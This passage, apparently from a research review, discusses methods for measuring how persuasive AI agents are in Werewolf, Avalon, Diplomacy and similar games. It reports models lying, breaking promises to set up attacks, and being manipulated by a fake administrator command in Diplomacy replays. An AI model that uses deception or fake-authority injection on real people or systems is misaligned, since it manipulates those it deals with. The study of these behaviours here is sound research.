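The rewriter also changes the content of speeches. In the draft of one Werewolf speech, the Seer announces its role and reports that Player 5 is a werewolf. In the rewritten version, the Seer omits both facts, argues that Player 5 was suspiciously quick to agree with another player, and asks Player 3 for an opinion. Player 3 then votes against Player 5. Hiding the Seer's role protects it from the werewolves that night, which a human player would consider good strategy. In a social simulation, the rewriter turns a draft that only repeats a wish to go camping into an offer to book a cabin with a bed and shower, and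 the offer wins agreement.

In bargaining over products, the rewriter raised a buyer's rate of completed deals from 33.2% to 46.8%. A rewriter that can change offers could produce this gain by bidding differently, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of wording. The rewritten speeches also tended to be longer, and length alone may affect listeners.

Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six AI agents. With the rewriter, ReAct's win rate rose from 20.7% to 28.8% and LSPO's from 41.3% to 44.1%. With roughly 80 seats per agent, chance could account for either change. People also cast fewer votes against the agents that used the rewriter, which fits with their speeches drawing less suspicion. Zhang and colleagues published the work at ACL 2026, a peer-reviewed computational linguistics conference.

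### Replacing the inference

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) made the opposite change. Its agent, GRAIL, plays a six-player version of Avalon with four Good players and two Evil ones, and only the Evil players know who is who. A leader proposes a party and everyone votes on it. If the party is approved, its members vote in secret on the quest, which fails if any member votes for failure. Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed ones.

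Much of Avalon is deduction. Suppose a smaller game has five players, two of them Evil. Alice and Bob fail a quest, and then Carol and Dave fail another. Each pair must contain one Evil player, so Eve is Good. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters got this wrong.

GRAIL makes such deductions with a factor graph, a probability model that links the players' hidden roles to the parties, votes and quest results. The graph enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil. A small neural network, trained on the moves, but not the chat, from more than 100,000 games, estimates how well each role fits the record. A fixed rule always approves the first party, and approves later ones only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil. The language model receives these probabilities and the proposed party, and writes messages defending or opposing it.

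The language model also reads the chat and assesses whether each player now seems more or less likely to be Evil, and the graph adjusts its starting probabilities accordingly. Replacing the language model therefore changes how well GRAIL interprets the chat as well as how it writes messages, which complicates the experiment.

In the study with people, three copies of an agent and one person formed the Good team against two people playing Evil. The participants were novices and did not know that any of the players were AI. Teams with GRAIL won 67% of 15 games, and teams with OpenAI's o4-mini won 27% of another 15 (p = 0.054). With so few games, GRAIL's result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 42% to 85%. The two agents also differed in their choices and their messages, so this comparison can't show which mattered.

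Games between agents come closer to changing how moves are chosen while keeping the speaker the same. GRAIL and ReCon, an earlier Avalon agent, both ran on GPT-4.1. Playing as the Good team, GRAIL won 75% of its games on average and ReCon won 43%, over 80 games each. Since the same model wrote both agents' messages, though from different prompts, most of the gap probably comes from how they infer players' hidden roles.

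The researchers also removed parts of GRAIL. Without the graph, its win rate fell sharply as the language model got smaller. With the graph but no information from the chat, GRAIL still won 75% of 40 games using the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and larger models made little difference. In that version the language model affects only the messages, so changing its size in effect changes only the speaker. GRAIL's win rate therefore seems to depend little on how good the speaker is.

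But the listeners in those games may have made persuasion nearly impossible. If all four Good players were copies of GRAIL, as in the main games between agents, none of them used the chat to choose a vote, so the messages could influence only the two Evil players. The test would then show that GRAIL's inference can win without persuading its teammates, but not what a better speaker could add when teammates use the chat to vote.

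Adding one GRAIL agent to three ReCon agents raised the team's average win rate only from 20% to 23%, while a full team of GRAIL agents reached 68%. A party needs four of six votes, so a lone agent that has worked out who is Evil has to convince others. GRAIL apparently did not, although 40 games per team could have been too few to detect a moderate benefit. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that it often fails to convey its reasoning persuasively. Participants in the human study nevertheless rated its suggestions as more helpful than those of human teammates (p = 0.035), perhaps because the suggestions rested on better inferences.

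*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, by Rahimirad and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS 2025 and in the peer-reviewed proceedings of ACL 2026. The paper includes no silent games and no games in which a stronger writer composes the messages for the same graph and the teammates use the chat. Either would help show how much GRAIL's messages contribute.

### Replaying a saved position

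Full games are an inefficient way to compare speakers, because an early speech affects the result only through years of later moves. An experimenter can instead save a game just before the players talk, including everyone's past messages and private notes, and replay that moment with different speakers.

Suppose France needs an English fleet to support its attack on Belgium. England orders the support in 34 of 100 replays with writer A and 52 of 100 with writer B. The difference is 18 percentage points (95% interval roughly 4 to 32), and France's play can't explain it because France gives the same order in all 200 replays. To learn how much the extra support helps France, the experimenter has to play some of the games to the end, since gaining Belgium may not change who wins.

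Duffy and colleagues call their version Critical State Analysis. It is part of their Diplomacy framework, which benchmarks 13 models and was published in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the AAAI 2026 conference on artificial intelligence. The method replays one phase 30 to 120 times and processes about one-eightieth as much text as the same number of full games would. An experiment with 120 replays can cost less than $10.

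The persuasion test started from a position in the spring of 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini took turns as Turkey, and Mistral-Small ran all the other powers. Turkey was told to improve its relations using one of six methods, with 20 trials of each. It succeeded with a power if that power stopped labelling it an enemy after one phase of negotiation.

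A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked best, succeeding in 31% of cases. Lies succeeded in 11%. Both lies and sincere apologies did markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which rarely worked. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved little without the fake command. All three models had the same position and listeners, so better play in earlier turns can't explain the difference between them.

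The results are weaker evidence of how persuasive the models would be in a real game. A fake command exploits a weakness in how a language model follows instructions, and a person would probably not take it seriously. All the listeners were copies of one small model. A method that never succeeded in 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 16%. A listener risks nothing by changing a label, whereas an order to support Turkey would put its own units at risk. The replays stopped before any orders were given, so they can't show whether the friendlier powers would have stopped attacking.

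Testing only one position also favours some kinds of speech. Apologies may work unusually well for a weak power that everyone hates, and threats may work better for a strong one. An experimenter should therefore sample positions from many games before seeing how any writer performs.

### Promises that the mover breaks

A swapped speaker may make promises that the mover then breaks, which can inflate the measured interaction effect. But broken promises are common even when the same model writes the messages and chooses the moves. Duffy and colleagues had four models play France in eight games each, then used GPT-4o to find promises in their messages and judge whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their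 promises to stay neutral. Repeated runs of the judging agreed only moderately, but an experimenter can't assume that an unswapped player keeps its promises.

The number of broken promises matters less than whether breaking them helps. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, Kimi-K2, playing France, pressed Italy to accept a French army in Tuscany. Italy complied fully, and France later used that army to invade, so the lie set up the attack. A hybrid that breaks promises at random loses just as much trust without first getting its army into Tuscany.

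Limiting the writer to promises in the mover's brief prevents such accidents, but it also stops a skilled negotiator from finding a deal the mover had not considered. Letting the mover read new promises and honour them allows such deals, but then a new writer can change the moves, so the play is no longer completely fixed. Running the swap both ways, and reporting how many promises each hybrid kept, at least shows how much the choice matters.

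### A model with no separate speaker

GRAIL and DeepRole each have a boundary between one program and another. A general language model that plays the whole game has no such boundary, because its own messages help shape its moves. If another model writes those messages, the first model's play may change even if its instructions stay the same.

An experimenter can separate choosing moves from writing messages by running two copies of the model, one to choose the moves and one to write messages from a brief. This pair is a new player and needs its own test. Suppose the whole model wins 40% of its games and the pair wins 33%, so that splitting the model has lowered the win rate by 7 points. If replacing the writer then raises the pair's win rate to 39%, the new writer has added 6 points, but it would seem slightly harmful if the pair were compared only with the whole model.

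The 6 points apply to a player whose words are written from a brief. They may not apply to the whole model, which can change its plan while writing. The more that separating planning from writing hurts performance, the less swapping the speaker can help us understand the model people use.

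## Recording what listeners intend before and after a message

Splitting a model into a mover and a writer changes the player under study. Observing the listeners avoids this problem because the model still plays as a whole. Each listener records its planned move or vote before the conversation and makes its final choice afterwards. A suggestion succeeds if the listener adopts it and had not already planned to.

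### The persuasion success rate

Wongkamjan and colleagues put this rule into a formula. Let *a* be the action that the speaker suggests, *I* the set of orders that the listener planned before the talks, and *F* the set that the listener finally submits. Then

Per(*I*, *a*, *F*) = 1 if *a* is in *F* but not in *I*, and 0 otherwise.

The persuasion success rate is the sum of these scores divided by the number of suggestions.

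In one example, Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, a sea area next to Sweden, and plans to move it to the North Sea. England asks Germany to move the fleet into Sweden instead (the suggested action *a*) and promises support from Norway.

| Germany's plan | Germany's final order | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | 1 | Germany adopted a move it had not planned |
| North Sea | North Sea | 0 | Germany kept to its plan |
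| Sweden | Sweden | 0 | Germany had already planned the move |
| North Sea | Denmark | 0 | Germany changed its plan, but not to England's suggestion |

If Germany sends the fleet to Denmark, England scores 0 even though its message may have changed Germany's mind. Many successful lies also score 0, as in the rulebook's example, where Russia falsely says that its army is leaving Prussia but never suggests the orders that Germany then writes. A message that persuades a wavering ally to keep to its plan scores 0 too. The measure covers successful requests, which are only part of persuasion.

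The choice of denominator can also change which player looks more persuasive. Suppose Anna and Ben each make 100 suggestions. Anna's listeners had already planned 60 of hers, and they adopt 12 of the other 40. Ben's listeners had already planned 20 of his, and they adopt 16 of the other 80. Anna's success rate is 12% across all suggestions, and Ben's is 16%. Among only the suggestions that could have changed a plan, Anna's rate is 30% and Ben's is 20%. Strong planners may look unpersuasive when every suggestion is counted, because they often recommend moves that a sensible ally already plans to make.

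Without a record of what the listener planned before a message, a researcher can only check whether the final orders match the request. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) gives an example in which Turkey apologises to Russia for an earlier betrayal and proposes attacks on Moscow and Warsaw. Russia orders both attacks, and the paper treats the coordinated orders as evidence of successful persuasion. But in the same phase Russia asks Turkey to support an attack on Moscow from St Petersburg, so it may have wanted Moscow anyway. A record of the orders Russia planned before the talks would show whether Turkey's message changed them.

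### Cicero's games against people

Wongkamjan and colleagues used the formula in 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. They recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and Cicero filled the remaining seats. In total, people took 69 seats and Cicero took 99. Games typically ended after 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn.

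People entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation. Cicero chooses a set of moves before it writes its messages, so the researchers logged those moves as its plan. They used the parser from their self-play games to find suggested moves in the messages, and compared these with the listener's planned and final orders.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Its copies finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power, although the difference varied widely between powers. Cicero averaged 7.9 centres as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, and 4.1 as Italy, compared with 3.9 for people.

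People were more persuasive. Both people and Cicero made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but their success rates differed.

| Speaker | Listener | Messages | Persuasion success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2,276 | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 6,960 | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% |

At an attempt rate of 8%, people would have made roughly 180 attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero would have made roughly 560. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap would run from about 4 to 17 points. The true uncertainty is greater because many attempts came from the same players in the same games, but chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap.

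Cicero could have had as much influence overall as people did, despite its lower success rate per attempt. The same figures imply that Cicero succeeded with people about 60 times, and that people succeeded with other people about 40 times. Cicero had more seats and sent about twice as many messages per seat, so it could change a similar number of orders even if its messages were less persuasive.

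The detector makes errors too. The researchers checked it against expert judgements on a sample of about 4,800 messages. Of the cases it flagged, 81% were real persuasion (a precision of 0.81), and it found 72% of the real cases (a recall of 0.72). At those rates, every 100 flagged cases correspond to about 113 real ones. If the errors were equally common for both kinds of speaker, the corrected rates would be about 24% for people and 12% for Cicero, so people would still be about twice as successful.

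The detector's errors may differ between Cicero and human players. It looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that players reach over a long exchange. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's messages as more transactional and say that top human players rely on building alliances. If people spread their persuasion over more messages than Cicero did, the detector missed more of it and the true gap is larger. But if more of Cicero's suggestions were moves that its listeners had already planned, its measured rate would be too low, because those suggestions score 0.

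Wongkamjan and colleagues published the peer-reviewed study at ACL 2024, but its results apply to Cicero, a system from 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), which introduced Cicero, describes a language model joined to a separate planner that infers the other players' intentions and chooses moves. The language model then writes messages that serve those moves. This design makes it easy for Cicero to win without being persuasive. A general language model has no dedicated planner to make up for weak messages, and its training is very different, so neither the 20 wins nor the 10.9% is a good guide to how a current model would do.

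### Whether distrust explains the gap

The researchers told players beforehand that some opponents would be computers, and asked them to guess which. They scored the guesses with an F-score, which penalises both missed bots and people wrongly identified as bots, and has a maximum of 1. The guesses were fairly accurate by the end of the first movement turn, at 0.58, and improved to 0.81 by the end of the game. A person could therefore reject a suggestion because it came from a machine, however well Cicero had worded it.

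Players also marked every message they received as true or false. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. Cicero's behaviour does not obviously justify the difference, since it broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. These commitment rates are rough because only about half of the broken commitments the detector flagged were real. Players were also poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five in the 2,276 messages between people.

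Suspicion of individual messages can explain very little of the gap between Cicero's success rate and that of human speakers. Suppose that people never follow a suggestion they think is a lie, and that they doubt suggestions as often as other messages. The success rate on messages people believed would then be 10.9 / (1 − 0.144) = 12.7% for Cicero and 21.1 / (1 − 0.071) = 22.7% for human speakers. The gap would shrink only from 10.2 points to 10.0.

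A broader reluctance to work with a machine could matter more. A player can believe Cicero's offer of support and still prefer a human ally. In 52% of responses to the survey after the games, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs. The figure for other players was 31%. People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other, in about 5% of messages versus 2%. A player who plans to betray Cicero has little reason to follow its advice.

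Cicero's responses give some evidence on whether distrust of machines explains people's advantage in persuasion, because Cicero presumably has no bias against machines. People persuaded it in 8.6% of attempts and other copies of Cicero did so in 7.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People therefore had a clear advantage only when the listener was also a person. Distrust of machines would produce that pattern, but so would a human skill that works only on people, such as appealing to friendship. Cicero may also have been hard for anyone to persuade because it relied on its own planner.

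Cicero's messages may also have given players good reason to ignore them. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says that what Cicero writes is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". A player who ignores the messages after noticing this is not acting out of prejudice against AI. To separate such prejudice from a reaction to the messages themselves, an experimenter could show people the same messages with the sender labelled at random as a person or an AI. The study shows that Cicero got less cooperation from people who knew they might be talking to a machine, but not how much it would have got from people who didn't know.

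### Changes of mind that would have happened anyway

Players often change their plans without being persuaded. They may notice a threat, think of a better move or be undecided. Language models also change their plans because their answers vary when they are given the same text twice.

For example, suppose a villager model votes to eliminate Dana 60% of the time and Eve 40% of the time (the numbers are invented). The experimenter asks for its vote once before a speech against Eve and once after, and the speech has no effect. The model will still answer Dana first and Eve second in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases, and the formula would count each of these as a successful persuasion.

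*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this background change can be. Seven copies of a DeepSeek chat model played 30 games of Werewolf. The researchers saved each game at the start of every in-game day and replayed that day many times. In some replays they rewrote one player's speeches in simpler or richer language while keeping the content the same, and they left the speeches unedited in the control replays.

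Even in the control replays, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from those in the original game. Simpler language raised this figure by 2.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to 4.8) and richer language by 1.8 points (−0.8 to 4.6). Without the control, an experimenter would have seen about 16% of votes change with simpler language and might have attributed all of those changes to the wording. No effect on votes remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

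This preprint tested only how the phrasing of a claim affects listeners, so making the claim at all may still influence them. All the listeners were also copies of one model. The preprint's figures count a change to any other vote, while the persuasion success rate counts only changes to the suggested vote. An experimenter therefore can't subtract 14.2 points from a success rate, and has to measure how often listeners reach the suggested choice on their own.

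The direct way to measure a suggestion's effect is to withhold it and see what the listener does. Suppose an experimenter saves 200 Diplomacy positions in which speaker A is about to suggest an order that the listener has not planned. In these invented results, the listener gives that order in 36 positions after reading the suggestion and in 14 when the experimenter removes it. A's success rate is 18%, but the listener would have given the order 7% of the time anyway, so the suggestion added 11 percentage points (95% interval roughly 5 to 17). Speaker B, tested in the same way, has a success rate of 15% and a background rate of 2%, for a gain of 13 points. A's success rate is higher partly because A more often suggests orders that listeners would have given anyway.

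The 11 points are a net effect. The gain would also be 22 in 200 if A's message won over 30 listeners and put off 8 who would otherwise have made the move. Replaying each position many times can reveal these opposing effects, because the probability of the suggested order would rise in some positions and fall in others.

Wongkamjan and colleagues did not subtract a background rate, meaning the share of suggested moves that players would have made anyway. Subtracting it could make human speakers' advantage over Cicero look larger. If the rate were 5% for both, the gains would be 16.1 points for human speakers and 5.9 for Cicero, and the ratio between them would rise from 1.9 to 2.7. The true rates may differ between the two, since people are more likely to discover a strong move on their own than a weak one.

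Recording a listener's plan can affect the choice. A person who has written down an order may feel committed to it, and a model that has named a suspect may repeat the name because it is now part of the text it reads. With a model, the experimenter can avoid this by asking for the plan in a copy of the game, so that the listener in the real game never sees the question or its answer. Asking the copy 20 times also gives a probability for each vote instead of a single random answer. Nobody can copy a person, but the experimenter can ask only half the players for their plans and check whether the other half choose differently.

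### Vote tracking in Werewolf

Werewolf suits this method because each player makes one public choice a day and most of the discussion is about that choice. In some games of its 2025 benchmark, Foaster.ai asked the villagers after each message how willing they were to eliminate a particular player. The log from one of these games covers three villagers, all run by Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they discuss Nina, a werewolf run by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

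| Point in the discussion | Bob | Hugo | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| After Eve accuses Nina | 58% | 62% | 55% |
| After Liam links Nina to Mona | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| After Hugo questions Mona | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| After Mona and Nina defend themselves | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| After Bob commits to voting for Nina | 85% | 85% | 80% |

The log shows when the group made up its mind much better than the final vote does. The largest increase followed Bob's commitment, and the werewolves' defence lowered two of the three figures. However, each time one of these three villagers spoke, the speaker's own figure rose the most. Liam's rose by 15 points after his message, Hugo's by 9 and Bob's by 20. Those increases can't have come from one player persuading another. The model may have reached its conclusion while writing the message, or become more confident because it had taken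 a public position.

Even without counting the speakers' own figures, Hugo's rose by 12 points after Bob's message and Liam's by 10. Bob may not have caused all of this increase, because the game wasn't replayed without his message. Nina had given evasive answers just before it, and the other villagers might have turned against her after thinking about them for another turn. Much of the evidence was also public, and any careful villager could have noticed that only Mona had voted for Nina in an earlier election for mayor. This was one example game, so it illustrates the method but can't support a general result.

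The benchmark's main measure of manipulation is the share of days on which the village eliminates one of its own members while the tested model plays the werewolves, and it doesn't use these logs. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 scored 93% on both the first and second days and won 96.7% of its games overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second, and Kimi-K2 fell from 53% to 30%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest scores, 14% and 0%.

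GPT-5 led on both wins and manipulation, but the two results are not independent. Werewolves win by outlasting the villagers, so each mistaken elimination brings them closer to winning. A model that often wins as the werewolves will usually have a high manipulation score, whatever the reason for its success.

The game starts with four villagers and two werewolves, so a village that eliminated someone at random on the first day would choose a villager 67% of the time if nobody had died in the night, and 60% of the time if the werewolves had killed someone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60% is no better than random choice, and Kimi-K2's 53% is slightly worse. GPT-5's 93% is far above both random rates, even allowing for the small sample of about 30 games as the werewolves.

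Something other than persuasion could still account for part of that 93%. The two werewolves can vote together, which gives them two of the five or six votes before they persuade anyone. They also choose whom to kill at night, and killing the Seer leaves the village with less information. The mayor breaks ties, so a werewolf who wins the election, probably through persuasion, can then turn an even split into a mistaken elimination without persuading anyone else. Weak villagers may also vote for the wrong player without any encouragement.

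Foaster rates GPT-5 separately as a werewolf and as a villager, but the ratings don't show how much of its success came from its speeches rather than its votes and night kills. To measure the effect of the speeches, an experimenter could record the villagers' intended votes before the discussion, then replay the day with GPT-5's speeches and with another model's, keeping the night kills and werewolf votes fixed. If the villagers' votes shifted towards an innocent player only when they read GPT-5's speeches, those speeches would be responsible. Foaster, the company that ran the benchmark, published it without peer review.

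*WOLF*, a 2025 benchmark based on the game Werewolf, records how suspicious players are of each other in every round. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60%, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor settled at 44% to 46%, so players became better at telling the roles apart as the game went on. But each round also brings new votes and deaths, so a rise in suspicion between rounds can't be attributed to a particular message.

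*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) recorded the speaker's aim instead. In One Night Werewolf, a model played the Minion, who wants to protect the hidden werewolf. It chose a player who was not the werewolf and tried to get the others to vote for that player at the end. Training improved most models' results, though by very different amounts. Because the model chose its own target, it could have improved by arguing better or by picking players the others already suspected. Recording the listeners' votes before the discussion or assigning the target at random would distinguish these explanations.

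### Counting techniques instead of effects

A simpler approach is to count persuasive phrases in the messages. *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) did this in a text game based on Among Us, in which crewmates complete tasks while a hidden impostor tries to eliminate them. Eight models from four families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played 640 games, each with four crewmates and one impostor. One of the eight, Gemini 1.5 Flash, also read the discussions and tagged phrases that used any of 25 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic, distraction and lying.

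The tagger applied 23,571 tags and found 22 of the 25 techniques. The most common were appeals to logic and demands that others prove their innocence. The tagger's agreement with human annotators was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Players who used more tagged phrases won less often (correlation −0.237). This doesn't mean that persuasion made them lose, because a player under suspicion has to defend itself and may use more persuasive phrases when it is close to defeat. Roles could also produce the correlation. Impostors won only 39.4% of the games, so if they used more techniques than crewmates, the number of tags would correlate with losing even if every technique worked.

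The tags record what a speaker tried but not how anyone responded. In one game, an impostor called Dave began his alibi with the words "As Dave the impostor", apparently because the model had copied part of its private planning into the public message. He claimed to have been making coffee, which a tagger could reasonably mark as a lie or an appeal to credibility. The other players noticed the confession and voted him out. Impostors gave themselves away in this or a similar way in 31 games, but crewmates directly noticed it in only 8. Counting phrases therefore can't replace recording votes, because the same slip can get an impostor voted out by one group of listeners and have no effect on another.

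Questionnaires give even less direct evidence of how a message affects listeners. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, asked models how they would act in situations such as a negotiation or a public talk, and scored their answers from compliant to persuasive. Each model then played 72 games of Werewolf. Models nearer the persuasive end won 40% to 51% of their games, while those nearer the compliant end won 54% to 57%.

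The more persuasive models in this preprint were also worse at identifying other players' roles, getting 35% to 42% right, compared with 44% to 53% for the other models. They may have lost because they were worse at deduction, in which case the result reflects how well they played. The questionnaire measures how much models tend to push their views, not whether they convince anyone. If the researchers had recorded the other players' intended votes before and after each speech, they could have tested whether models with high questionnaire scores changed more votes.

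## Games in which persuasion is the only task

Even when a study records what listeners planned before each message, the speaker still makes moves in the game, and those moves can also change beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can change beliefs through actions. The opposite approach is a game in which the speaker can only send messages, so better moves can't explain a win. The listener makes the one choice that matters, and the speaker wins if the listener picks the option the speaker wants.

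A speaker may win by choosing the right facts, arguing well, inventing evidence or meeting a listener who likes to agree. Researchers can separate the effect of choosing the right facts from the other causes by running the same game with people and with a program that responds only to relevant facts. If a speaker persuades people but would have failed with the program, something besides its choice of facts probably persuaded them.

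### Three proposals and nine facts

MindGames, which is unrelated to the NeurIPS competition of the same name, uses this design. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used it in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* to compare people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Theory of mind is the ability to understand someone's behaviour from what they believe and want. The researchers studied a demanding form of it, planning theory of mind, which is the ability to use that understanding to work out how to change someone's beliefs or behaviour.

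Each game presents three proposals on a topic such as AI policy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, such as the safety, development speed and public trust of language models, which makes nine facts in all. The speaker knows all nine and the listener knows five. The listener likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and prefers the proposal with the highest total across the three.

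In the example below, the listener likes all three attributes, *x*, *y* and *z*. Brackets mark the four facts that the listener doesn't know and counts as zero. The speaker wants the listener to choose A.

| Proposal | *x* | *y* | *z* | Total at the start | Total with every fact | Total with only A's and C's hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | (+1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | (+1) | (+1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
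| C | +1 | 0 | (−1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The listener starts with C. A speaker who reveals everything makes the listener switch to B. To get the listener to choose A, the speaker has to reveal the hidden facts about A and C and say nothing about B. Revealing just one of these facts produces a tie, and the program settles ties by keeping its earlier preference, C.

The right message depends on the listener's values. If another listener likes *x* and *y* but dislikes *z*, the same two facts lower A's total to −1 and raise C's to 2, so the message backfires. In the revealed condition, the speaker can see the listener's values and the five facts the listener already has, and can win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the speaker sees neither and has to find out by asking.

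### The same game with three kinds of listener

In the first experiment, the listener was the program, which Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. GPT-4o classified whether the speaker revealed a fact or asked about the bot's knowledge or values in each message. The bot then added any new facts to its totals and sent a scripted reply. It answered questions truthfully, treated every fact it received as true, and never volunteered information. o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The human speakers were 124 people who had played 401 games for an earlier study.

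The second experiment replaced the bot with people. The researchers assigned them values, showed them five facts and offered a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third experiment, listeners kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The researchers recruited 152 participants for the second experiment and 79 for the third, and divided them between speakers and listeners. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or o3.

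Each cell in the table gives the speaker's success rate, with the number of games in brackets. The p-values are for the difference between o3 and the human speakers and are not corrected for multiple tests.

| Listener | Condition | Human speakers | o3 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% (199) | 65% (about 200) | < 0.001 |
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% (202) | 6% (about 200) | < 0.001 |
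| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35% (62) | 66% (35) | 0.005 |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% (44) | 51% (43) | 0.103 |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 54% (48) | 94% (18) | 0.013 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% (57) | 43% (23) | 0.582 |

o3's 6% against the bot in the hidden condition is no better than guessing. Of the nine facts, two help the speaker, two harm it and five make no difference. A speaker who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

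(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then revealing both useful ones. The product peaks at *n* = 6, where it is 0.221 × 0.340, or 7.5%. o3 revealed 5.3 facts per hidden game on average, and revealing five facts at random would win 7.4% of the time.

People revealed only 2.5 facts per hidden game and asked 6.1 questions. o3 asked 4.7, but sometimes too late. A speaker can't take back a fact, so revealing one before learning the bot's values can ruin the game. In one game about AI policy, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't ask about the bot's values until its fourth message, and the bot turned out to dislike both effects.

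With human listeners, o3's success rate in the hidden condition rose to 51% and 43%, although it asked less than one question per game. Human speakers improved much less, from 29% to 34% and 37%. They no longer had a clear lead over o3 in the hidden condition, and o3 still led in the revealed condition.

The results with human listeners are less certain than those with the bot, because Moore and colleagues excluded unfinished games and those in which the listener's first choice didn't match the assigned or estimated values. That left 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. Most of the exclusions were for mismatched first choices, which listeners made before the conversation, so the speaker can't have influenced them. But o3's 94% comes from 17 wins in 18 games, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 73% to nearly 100%.

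After correction for testing seven hypotheses, o3's lead in the revealed condition remained significant in the second experiment (p = 0.025) but fell just short of significance in the third (p = 0.051). With the mismatched games included, this lead was significant in both experiments, and so was o3's lead in the third experiment's hidden condition (p = 0.028). However, some of the added listeners may have favoured the speaker's proposal from the start. An earlier abstract of *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* claimed that language models outperformed human speakers in every condition with human listeners. The current version claims a significant advantage only in the revealed conditions.

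### Unable to plan, or not inclined to ask

o3's failure with the bot could mean that it can't plan around another mind, or that it doesn't think to ask questions first. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, offer the best evidence on this. They had tested earlier models on the bot, and their human participants are the ones in the table's first two rows.

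OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its revealed games. In hidden games, people won 29% and o1-preview's win rate was 11 points lower (p = 0.006), which was not significantly better than 10%, a generous allowance for chance. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of revealed games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. All these models did about equally badly in hidden games. Reasoning therefore helped models choose facts once they knew what the listener wanted, but it didn't help them find out what that was. o3, a later model, also failed the hidden games.

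People's success rate in hidden games rose from 0% after the first message to 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight. o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, whereas people revealed 0.5 and asked more questions.

The researchers then varied the instructions for hidden games, with 20 games per version. A hint that the speaker might ask about preferences did not help o1-preview. When the instructions included an example of a well-played game, its success rate rose from about 20% to 60%. When each turn required an explicit choice between asking a question and revealing a fact, the rate reached 80%, about the same as in the revealed condition. With only 20 games, the 95% interval for that rate is about 56% to 94%, but even the lower end is far above the model's usual rate.

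o1-preview could therefore use the answers once something in the instructions led it to ask. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is part of having a theory of mind, since a speaker with a good model of the listener would notice what it doesn't know. That is a reasonable definition. But if an example or a change of format can supply the missing step, a low score in the hidden condition is a poor guide to how a model would do with better instructions. The same changes did not rescue every model. DeepSeek-R1 improved only when it had to choose between asking and revealing, and the non-reasoning models asked more questions without winning more.

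Moore and colleagues published the 2025 study at COLM, a peer-reviewed conference on language modelling. The 2026 paper is a preprint. It doesn't report these variations for o3, so o3 may also have failed mostly because it didn't ask. Neither study tested a model from 2026.

### Why people were easier to persuade

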